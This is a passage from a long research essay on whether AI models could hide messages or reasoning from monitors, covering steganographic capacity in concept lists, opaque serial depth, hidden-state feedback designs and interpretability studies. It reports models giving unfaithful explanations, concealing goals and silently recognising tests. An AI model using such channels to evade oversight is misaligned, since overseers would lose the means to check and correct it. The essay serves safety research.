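where the sum runs over every possible piece of content x. This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case the system is perfectly secure, and Eve can do no better than guess.

For example, suppose "quality" appears on half of all ordinary lists for kettle recommendations, but on three-quarters of lists with a hidden message. The relative entropy is

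0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits.

Cachin proves that if Eve never accuses an innocent sender, she misses hidden content with a probability of at least 2^−ε, which is 87% here. A single list therefore gives her very little evidence. But if she sees 100 independent lists, "quality" will appear on about 50 of them if the sender is innocent and about 75 if the lists carry hidden content, a difference that is hard to miss.

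To leave no trace at all, the hidden message has to fit within the variation that ordinary content already has. Let E be the message, K a secret key that Alice and Bob share, and S what Alice sends. The amount that Bob can learn about E from S is

I(E; S | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

The first step holds because S can't convey more information than it contains, and the second because knowing the key can't increase uncertainty about S. The final equality holds because perfect security requires S to have the same distribution as ordinary content C, and therefore the same entropy. If "quality" appears on half of ordinary lists, its presence or absence can convey at most 1 bit of hidden information. The limit falls to 0.47 bits if it appears on 90% of them, and to zero if it always appears.

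*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the number of hidden bits can approach this limit, the entropy, for long blocks of content from sources with limited memory. Entropy is therefore a fairly exact measure of capacity, and for text it is much lower than the size of the vocabulary suggests. In the earlier Colosseum example, "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan" had probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%, so the choice of word has an entropy of 0.58 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three words were equally likely.

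The same reasoning leaves much less room for hidden information in concept lists. Cachin measures security given circumstances that everyone knows about, such as the day's news. For a language model, these would include the input text. Once the input is fixed, an honest model produces only one list, so the entropy of ordinary lists is zero. An auditor with an honest copy of the model could rerun it on the same input and notice any difference in the list, however harmless the concept names looked.

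Cachin's model of steganography assumes that all parties know the distribution of ordinary content, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the same assumption. Cachin also describes a scheme that works without this knowledge, but only for content made of independent repetitions, and the words of a text depend on each other. But an auditor of a real language model can compare its lists only with that model's own past lists. If the model has behaved in the same way since training, those lists contain hidden content too, and the auditor will take it as normal.

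The setup also assumes that Alice and Bob share a key in advance over a secure channel, and that Eve knows everything about their system except the key. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* points out that hiding the existence of a message doesn't strictly require a key, as long as the message already looks like random noise. But Bob must still know how to read what he receives.

Cachin cautions that if ordinary content consisted of random bits, the definition would count an encrypted message as perfectly secure, because it looks random too. Yet, he notes, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The definition's usefulness therefore depends on how accurately ordinary content is described. Researchers have used language models to hide messages in generated text that is statistically close to ordinary text, but *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*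 (2025) warns that matching the distribution may give a false sense of security if it misses higher-level differences between texts. This is mildly reassuring for concept lists, because an auditor who understood the topic might find a list odd even if its statistics were normal.

### Who would read the message?

This theory assumes a receiver. In Steerling-8B, the immediate receiver is the output head. However many distinctions a list of concepts can encode, the token it helps to choose can carry at most 16.6 bits, and usually carries far fewer because most text is predictable.

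The output head is also a weak decoder because it only adds up the contributions of the active concepts, so a pair of concepts has no effect on a logit beyond the sum of their separate effects. Some combinations can still change the top prediction. Suppose "ancient monuments" and "travel" each add 2 to the logit for "Rome", which starts at 0, while "Milan" has a fixed logit of 3. Either concept alone leaves "Milan" ahead, but together they put "Rome" ahead by 4 to 3.

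A linear head cannot implement some other combinations, such as favoring "Rome" whenever exactly one of the two concepts is fully active and "Milan" whenever both or neither are. The two "Rome" cases average to a state with both concepts at half strength, and the two "Milan" cases average to the same state. Because the logits are linear, "Rome" and "Milan" would each need to have the higher logit in that state, which is impossible.

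A more elaborate code would need a component that can process the list non-linearly. The backbone could do that, but it doesn't receive the list. At the next step it receives the chosen token, and attention gives it direct access to hidden states from earlier layers, so it can get information from earlier positions without decoding concept names.

A reader could also be a separate system, and one already exists. To find training passages that resemble an output, the Guide Labs team averages the final representation, including its known, unknown and residual parts, over a chunk of text. They feed the result into a small neural network, which matches it against an index of about 11 billion passages. The network is non-linear, so it could in principle respond to combinations that the output head can't. But it is trained only to match similar passages, and it returns those passages to a person.

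The Guide Labs team also hopes that software agents' decisions will break down into concepts that someone can monitor and correct while the agent works. If the monitor were another language model whose comments went back to the agent, it would be a capable reader of the concept lists and could act on them. So could a second copy of the same model that received the lists as input. People who read the lists are usually in the position of Eve, the eavesdropper, rather than Bob, the intended recipient, because they are looking for signs of trouble and don't know any code hidden in the concepts.

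### From capacity to arbitrary plans

The worry that a model could express arbitrary plans in benign concepts depends on several premises. The easiest to accept is that the concepts could carry enough information. Even a choice among the 2^123 plausible concept lists for a kettle recommendation could encode about 30 tokens of text, and a longer plan could extend over several positions. The plan would also need a reader that could decode it. Ordinary use of Steerling-8B doesn't include one, although developers could introduce one unintentionally.

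Something in training would also have to make such a code more likely to develop. The concept loss mostly makes it less likely. For a concept that isn't among a chunk's labels, the loss is the sum of −ln(1 − k_t) over the chunk's tokens, where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. A single activation of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and even an activation of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens adds 1.5.

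Concepts that do belong to the passage can vary more in strength. One token with a high activation is enough to match the label, so the loss hardly depends on how strong the concept is elsewhere in the chunk. The concepts that look most natural on the list are therefore the least constrained. This is a weakness of labels that apply to whole chunks, but it does not by itself imply that the model would use the variation to carry a message.

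In Steerling-8B there is little reason to encode a message in the named concepts, because the concept loss would not affect a message in the unknown concepts or the residual term. The unknown concepts have a capacity of 1,412 bits by the same count. The residual term is even less restricted, since it is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no labels and no cap. The scenario is more relevant to a strict bottleneck, where named concepts are the only route to the output. It would also be more relevant if training punished certain listed concepts while still rewarding the behavior behind them.

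A model can also pursue a hidden goal without sending a hidden message, as the kettle model does. If eight brands are on sale, its choice among them carries at most 3 bits, and it states that choice openly by naming a brand.

The last premise is that sender and reader can learn the same code. The backbone and the output head routinely do, because they train together and every error in predicting a token corrects both. They learn to pass along whatever helps to predict tokens. A separate monitor that never trains with the model receives no such corrections, so there would be no signal to align how the model uses a given combination of concepts with how the monitor interprets it. Shared training, or a reward that depended on their joint success, could provide that signal.

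Two copies of the same model wouldn't have to develop a code from scratch, because they have the same weights and so tend to interpret inputs in the same way. But shared weights are not a secret key in Cachin's sense, because the developers have them too. A code that depended on the weights would stay secret only as long as nobody could work out what the weights do, whereas a perfectly secure system with a secret key would withstand any amount of analysis.

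## Must information pass through the final layer to influence later words?

In a standard transformer, information can influence later words without passing through the final layer. A later position can use what the middle layers computed at an earlier position, regardless of what the concept layer showed there. But the same architecture limits how many steps a chain of reasoning can run before part of it has to appear as text.

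### The grid of layers and positions

The computation is like a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. The embeddings are the bottom row, and the last hidden states are the top row. Within a column, each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer below. Attention connects the columns. It computes a key and a value from each hidden state. Later positions use the key to measure how relevant that state is to them, and the value is the information they copy from it.

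Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define what one unit of attention collects for position i in layer ℓ as

a(i, ℓ) = Σ_j s(h(i, ℓ−1), h(j, ℓ−1)) · v(h(j, ℓ−1)) / Z.

Here j runs over the positions up to i, s scores relevance, v gives the value, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Every hidden state on the right-hand side comes from layer ℓ−1, so layer 20 reads what layer 19 produced at earlier positions. A 32-layer model has no layer 33, so only the output head reads the hidden states from layer 32, and it uses each one to pick a single token.

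Programs that run these models cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the top layer's output never enters this cache.

For example, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and treat "Colosseum" as one token. Suppose that by layer 10, the hidden state in the "Colosseum" column encodes that the monument is in Rome. In layer 11, attention in the "of" column can match the key for "Colosseum" and copy its value. Later layers then carry the fact up the "of" column to the top, where the output head gives "Rome" the highest logit. The "Colosseum" column also continues to its own top row, where the concept layer and the output head predict the word after "Colosseum". That prediction doesn't affect the answer, so a program could skip the concept layer and the output head for every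 word of the prompt except the last and still get "Rome".

"Rome" does pass through a concept layer, the one at the top of the "of" column. Every word the model writes depends on the last hidden state in the column that produces it, so each word choice comes with a concept list. The intermediate results that pass sideways between columns have no such list.

In the kettle example, the backbone could select a brand while it processes the user's question. It might then write twenty words of general advice, with concept lists that are accurate but unrelated to the brand. When the model is about to name a kettle, attention can fetch the stored choice from a middle layer of an earlier column. The choice would affect a concept list only then, perhaps as a higher score for "quality".

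Steerling-8B connects its blocks of 64 tokens in the same way. The Guide Labs team describes a cache that keeps the keys and values of finished blocks, as in left-to-right models. The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer, so its output doesn't enter the cache either. Setting a concept to zero at one position can therefore change the token chosen there, but it doesn't change the cached states that later blocks read. Steering from an earlier layer onwards, as the team does, changes the cached states too.

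### Every step sideways is also a step up

A path through the grid can move up within a column or across to a later one. Moving to a later column also takes it up one layer, because layer 20 reads from layer 19. In a 32-layer model, any path therefore ends after 32 steps, however many columns it crosses. Wang and colleagues call the results in the cache "depth-frozen". A result from layer 20 remains available indefinitely, but only layers 21 to 32 can use it.

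Information can return to the bottom row only through a sampled token. The model looks up the token's embedding and starts a new column with it, which allows another 32 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain has up to 32,000 steps, with a sampled token at least every 32 steps.

The text determines every hidden state in a standard transformer. Someone with the weights could delete the cache, run the model on the text so far and get the same keys and values back, apart from rounding. The model has no other memory, and it computes each hidden state from the text in at most 32 steps.

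Theorists have worked out what this limit excludes by comparing a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from an input to an output. A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems even as the input length n grows, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Each gate in these circuits can check whether most of its inputs are 1, even if it has a thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal show how much more a transformer can compute if it can write tokens before it answers.

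| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can do |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine, such as a turnstile, reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Although these machines are very simple, if a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer that answers immediately can imitate every one of them on inputs of every length. The results also assume limited numerical precision, and those that show what a transformer can do use an idealised form of attention. They concern the best possible weights and growing inputs, so they don't show where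 a particular trained model will fail. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 survey, identifies connecting such results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, looked for the limit in small trained transformers. Each model was given a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and had to name their combined effect from 60 possibilities. Models that wrote down the running result after each step were 100% accurate on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced that writing with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Without any writing, a two-layer model kept track of about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

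So the limit is real, but eight layers handled far more than eight rearrangements. This is probably because a model can combine many pairs of rearrangements at once and then combine the results in pairs. Seven rounds are enough to combine 128 rearrangements. The limit of 32 steps is therefore much tighter for tasks where each step needs the result of the one before than for tasks that can be divided up like this.

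Models also don't always learn to do what the limit allows. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models to write down running results only at regular intervals, and these models did no better than guessing. Yet four layers were enough to track about 30 rearrangements when the researchers supplied the right answer at every position during training.

### Counting the steps between readable points

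*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative. It treats some intermediate results, usually the tokens, as interpretable and measures the longest chain of elementary operations between one such result and the next. This is more precise than counting layers, because a layer contains many operations. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds, since the first two additions can happen at once, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

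For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the opaque serial depth is at most 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text. At the model's maximum length, this bound is 4,490. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

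depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the size of the hidden state, S the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 tokens, the result is 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32. The researchers found no openly available model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

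By these counts, a readable final layer changes little. In Gemma 3 1B, the output head accounts for 12 of the 4,490 operations. If the model had a concept layer just before the head, and we counted its output as interpretable, the longest opaque stretch would only fall to 4,478, because the concept layer would split the chain almost exactly where the token already does.

### What the concept list adds to the text

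Long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the output as tokens, which anyone can already read. The concept list doesn't return to the first layer, so if two different lists led to the same token, the next column would start from the same embedding.

In practice, much of a model's reasoning does depend on the text it writes. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of open models with filler, accuracy on competition math problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of that reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing it.

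A person can read the tokens without understanding the reasoning behind them. He and colleagues note that their theorems hold even if the written reasoning is neither faithful nor readable. A token could also depend on cached results in a way a reader can't see. For example, if a model writes "yes" after comparing eight kettles in its middle layers, a reader doesn't know which comparison the word refers to.

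A concept list could help here by giving information about the last hidden state beyond the single token the model drew from it, including ideas that nearly led to a different word. If "advertising" were active when the model wrote "reliable", a reader would learn something that the word doesn't reveal. The concept layer would then work like a large set of probes at the top of each column, which can provide evidence about the reasoning even though the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

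Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that an interpretable result, whether it consists of tokens or concepts, is a snapshot of the computation and doesn't explain how the model got there. If one draft from a text diffusion model contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why. Ordinary written reasoning often does include such explanations, because models learn it from people who were explaining their thinking, but there are no similar human examples for lists of active concepts.

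### Storing results for words not yet written

A language model's architecture allows it to store results for later words, but training might not lead it to do so. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the alternative, called "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and those results happen to be useful later as well.

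Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later token also sends a training signal back to the earlier hidden states that attention read. In a model with a concept layer, this signal enters the earlier column through its middle layers and bypasses the concept layer at the top. To measure the signal's effect, the researchers trained some models "myopically", blocking it so that each position learned only from its own next token. The results suggested breadcrumbs and little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching grew more important with size and was no longer negligible in larger models.

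*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) complicates this picture with results from Gemma 2, a later and more capable model. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. The more a feature looked pre-cached, the less it tended to contribute to these predictions, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the test covers only information that helps predict particular words a few places ahead. For example, the location of the Colosseum could be worth storing in case a question about it comes up, even if it doesn't make any specific word more likely within the next five.

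*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that how much information about later tokens a model stores in advance depends on the task. The researchers compressed the hidden states from before the model's first output token into short codes, then measured how much the codes revealed about later tokens. For text generated from artificial grammars, the codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens. For path-finding tasks, they revealed a comparatively large amount about tokens further ahead, and this amount did not decline steadily with distance. This makes sense because choosing a good first step may require knowing the rest of the route.

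Breadcrumbs and pre-cached results reach later columns by the same path, but a concept list is more likely to show the breadcrumbs. Breadcrumbs help to choose the next token, so they have to affect the last hidden state. Pre-cached results, which most resemble plans, are useless for choosing the next token, so that prediction doesn't require them to reach the last hidden state.

### When the last hidden state becomes the next input

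Some newer designs do send hidden states back to the start of the network. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model can use its last hidden state as the next input instead of writing a token. It can repeat this many times before it returns to text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the opaque depth of this process as the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of such steps. For the 32-layer example above, 1,000 steps would raise it from 2,400 to 2.4 million.

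Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer still writes a token at every step, but it combines the token's embedding e with the last hidden state h from the previous position:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The sigmoid σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, so the token controls how much of each entry passes through. There are still up to 32,000 steps in total for 1,000 tokens, but the model now carries forward a continuous state along with the text, and the whole chain of steps can run through that state.

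The researchers trained models of this kind with one billion parameters. After training on 200 billion tokens and some instruction tuning, one solved 67.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text. The feedback increased pretraining compute by about 28%. Before instruction tuning, the model also tended to write shorter reasoning when it used the feedback, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden states. This effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that had to write out all their reasoning.

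In such a model, a readable final layer could lie on the path between steps, depending on where the feedback starts. The table shows this for 32 layers and 1,000 tokens.

| Design | What returns to a lower layer | Longest chain without relying on a token | Where a final concept layer would sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only the token | 32 | After the chain |
| Looped transformer, four loops | The hidden state, at the same position | 128 | After the last loop |
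| Feedback from layer 24 | A middle hidden state | About 24,000 | Off the path |
| Feedback from the last hidden state | The last hidden state | 32,000 | On the path, if the feedback starts after it |

The third design may perform better. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, varied which part of the network supplied the feedback and kept everything else fixed. Of the two models they tested, one did best with feedback from the seventh of its eight blocks and the other with feedback from the eighth of its ten. The researchers suggest that the final state may be too specialised for choosing the next token. The advantage over the final block was small, about 0.004 nats of prediction error, and each result came from a single run. Their own design lets every layer read all the deeper layers at the previous position, and it reduced the error by 0.022 to 0.024 nats.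 Only three of the nine earlier feedback designs they list rely on the final state alone. In the other six, information could bypass a readable final layer.

Even a concept layer on the feedback path would not necessarily limit what passes. With Steerling-8B's residual term, the layer's output equals its input, so the full hidden state would return to the start of the model. Without that term, all the feedback would have to pass through the concept activations, though the cache would still carry other results to higher layers. This would constrain the longest chains of computation, which no final layer does in a standard transformer.

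Putting a concept layer on the feedback path would also expose its concepts to a new training pressure. Wang and colleagues let corrections from later steps flow back through the fed-back state, and found that blocking them made performance worse. In a concept layer, the same corrections would push the activations to carry whatever helps the next step, whether or not it fits their labels. Sheffield and colleagues do not count an intermediate result as readable if training sends corrections through it, because the resulting changes need not correspond to anything a person would understand. By their rule, even a strict concept layer on the feedback path would not reduce the opaque depth.

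### Reading the states between steps

One intermediate design feeds back a weighted mixture of token embeddings instead of one token, and researchers disagree about how readable this mixture is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it as interpretable, partly because a 2025 study found that only a few lines of reasoning within it matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because a sum of several words' embeddings has no counterpart in natural language. Both groups expect that a hidden state will be hard to read if it is trained only to be useful.

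DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, passes continuous states between its drafts. The company's researchers reported in 2026 that they could often work out what those states encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome the work but predict that such methods will become less effective as models grow.

A successful probe can also be misleading. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a very small looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the hidden state after every loop performed perfectly, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input embeddings alone. The probes were detecting something already present in the input, so their success did not show what the loops computed.

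A different result from Wang and colleagues is more encouraging. They took four math solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that their model had written with feedback, and tried to reconstruct the hidden computation from the text. Three parallel passes through the network recovered the cached keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the reconstructed states gave the same top prediction for the next token in 99.88% of cases. The model could have used a chain of hundreds of fed-back states, but three passes reproduced nearly all of the chain's effect, so the model was using only a small part of its available opaque depth in these examples. But the researchers had trained it with at most three passes at a time, and a model trained on longer chains might use more.

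## What do models work out in earlier layers without showing it?

Ordinary language models compute intermediate results that never appear in their text, and researchers have found many of them in the middle layers. There is good evidence that these results are present, meaning that some tool can recover them from the hidden states. In fewer cases, there is also good evidence that the model uses them, since changing the result changes the output. A concept layer would be unable to show a result only if nothing could recover it from the last hidden state, which is much harder to establish.

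### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its hidden state at the line break represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. Since a language model writes one token at a time, it could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

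The researchers found this by training another network to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. This network has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers traced which features activate which others to diagram how the model may have reached its output. At the line break in the couplet, features for the sound of "it" activated features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". These then raised the score for "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

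The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's own hidden states. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to ones that suited "habit". They also suppressed both rhymes and added "green" at one position after another, but this affected the final word only at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

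This is strong evidence that the model uses the plan, at least in these poems, but it doesn't show how often models plan. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

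The next token after the line break is "His", and "rabbit" does little to help predict it. The plan to write "rabbit" seems to be pre-cached, meaning stored for later words. A concept list at the line break might therefore leave out rabbits, while the list at the end of the next line would probably include them.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without mentioning Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model works out the state first and also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In their diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

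Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers found the features for California in a similar prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so later layers must have used the state as an intermediate value. Only swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state needed a stronger intervention to work.

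Some internal effects of these interventions follow automatically from the method, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the Sacramento result.

The model adds numbers by a method that people would be unlikely to guess. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the sum is near 92, separately works out that the last digit is 5, and combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't describe the calculation the model had done.

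An unstated result can still affect the output. When the model works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9" and also feed the multiplication that gives 27. A readable final layer might therefore show some support for "9". "Texas" could also appear on a concept list, because it is the kind of subject that topic labels describe. But it would appear only if the last hidden state still contained it, which these experiments did not measure.

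### How the middle layers differ from the last

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active in each version. At each layer, for each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was highest in the middle layers and lower at the beginning and end. So the middle layers represent much of the content in a form that the languages share, and the last layers turn it into words of a particular language.

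The model uses the shared part to compute its answer. When asked for the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages, it used the same features for "opposite". The researchers replaced these with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. The replacement worked only at about four times the strength of the natural activation, so the model was not in a normal state.

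These results show a change of form between the middle and final layers, not a loss of content. If the model is about to write "grand" in French, a reader can tell from the word that the answer means "large", but not that the model reached it by taking the opposite of "small".

The gap between what earlier layers work out and what the output shows is more worrying when the output is wrong. Alex Mallen and colleagues demonstrated this early on, in their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They finetuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Then they trained linear probes on hidden states to recognise right answers. Probes on the middle layers usually identified the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

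The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's answers separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.95 in ordinary prompts but only 0.15 in "Bob" prompts, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.86 on the "Bob" prompts. The share recovered fell to 75% for questions harder than those used to train the probe.

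The probes worked best in the middle layers, which is probably the closest this kind of research has come to showing that information is lost towards the end. But a drop in a probe's accuracy can mean that the information has changed form. If the error is systematic, the last hidden state may contain the wrong answer and a sign that this is a "Bob" prompt, which together are enough to work out the right answer, but a linear probe trained on truthful prompts would miss this.

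The finetuning also makes the result easier to get, because the models had learned the right answers before they learned the errors. A small change near the output could produce wrong answers while leaving the middle layers largely intact. A model that had learned a false belief throughout pretraining might have no right answer for a probe to recover. Even when a probe does recover the right answer, that doesn't show that the model uses it in computing its output.

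### Concepts read from layer 15

Probes can find only what researchers have thought to label, so newer tools try to describe a hidden state without a prepared question. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one that looks much like a concept layer but reads from the middle of a finished model. If a is the hidden state after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the tool computes

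a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

The matrix W_enc and the offsets b score each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives these vectors and a question in plain language. It never receives the original hidden states, so its answers depend on 16 concepts per token that a person can look up.

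The first stage of training needs no labels, because the tool reads 16 tokens of web text and learns to predict the next 16. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as their employment or marital status. Huang and colleagues held back gender and age for testing. After about 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder answered questions about them roughly as well as a similar decoder that received the full hidden states. On some more complex tasks, though, limiting the decoder to the concept list reduced its performance.

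In one published example, the system message mentions "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The decoder receives only the hidden states from the user's question. It infers that Llama has assumed the user is a man, partly from a concept described as the name "Luis" and another described as "Jeff" in names and places. Neither name occurs in the conversation. The concepts evidently carry information about gender that their descriptions omit, so moving a concept list to an earlier layer doesn't solve the labelling problem.

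When Llama refuses a harmful request, its stated reason is typically the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation is legal liability, and concepts related to liability are active. Huang and colleagues describe such uses of the decoder as speculative. The model could represent a concept without acting on it, so a more direct test would be to suppress the liability concepts and see whether the refusal changes.

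In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report a simpler approach, an improved version of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens translates middle-layer hidden states into concepts by estimating how small changes to those states affect what the model computes later, averaged over many positions. Because some positions give very noisy estimates, the improved version groups similar states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In work they describe as preliminary, it found intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did.

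### Turning a hidden state into sentences

A sentence can express how concepts relate to each other, which a list of 16 concepts can leave out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains two additional copies of a language model. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a text about it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the text described a plan to end on "rabbit". This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found in an older model with a different method.

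A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true or even readable. The two copies train together, so they could in principle settle on a code that only they can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards readable or faithful explanations. But they found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

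The explanations contain errors. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a conversation in which nobody had written it. Readers can check an invented quotation against the conversation, but an invented motive is harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than single statements and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Generating the explanations also takes a lot of compute, because each hidden state requires hundreds of tokens.

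In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations indicated in 16% of cases that Claude represented the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% for a sample of real conversations.

The low figure for real conversations suggests that the method does not find tests everywhere. But the copy that writes the explanations is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from a suspiciously tidy scenario encoded in a hidden state that the scenario is a test, even if the original model had not. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the information was available than that the original model had worked it out and acted on it.

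Anthropic also tested the method on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated investigator had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. The investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the text explanations, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

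Like the kettle model, this model has an undisclosed goal behind answers that may each look merely eccentric. The experiment shows that a tool can sometimes read such a goal from hidden states without being given a label for it, but the investigator missed the goal at least 85% of the time. A user should therefore be only slightly reassured when such a tool finds no hidden goal.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate hidden states into text, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their accuracy on ordinary models also doesn't show how they would perform on a model trained against them.

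### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

The examples so far, such as a rhyme or the name of a state, take a person seconds to work out. Tests of whole problems give a better idea of how much current models can do before they write anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a math problem models can solve without written working. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this ability has grown. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong math competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

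*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post, covers a wider range of tasks and gives a less precise answer. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but too few were long enough to show where it would start to fail. The researchers therefore added hypothetical tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them.

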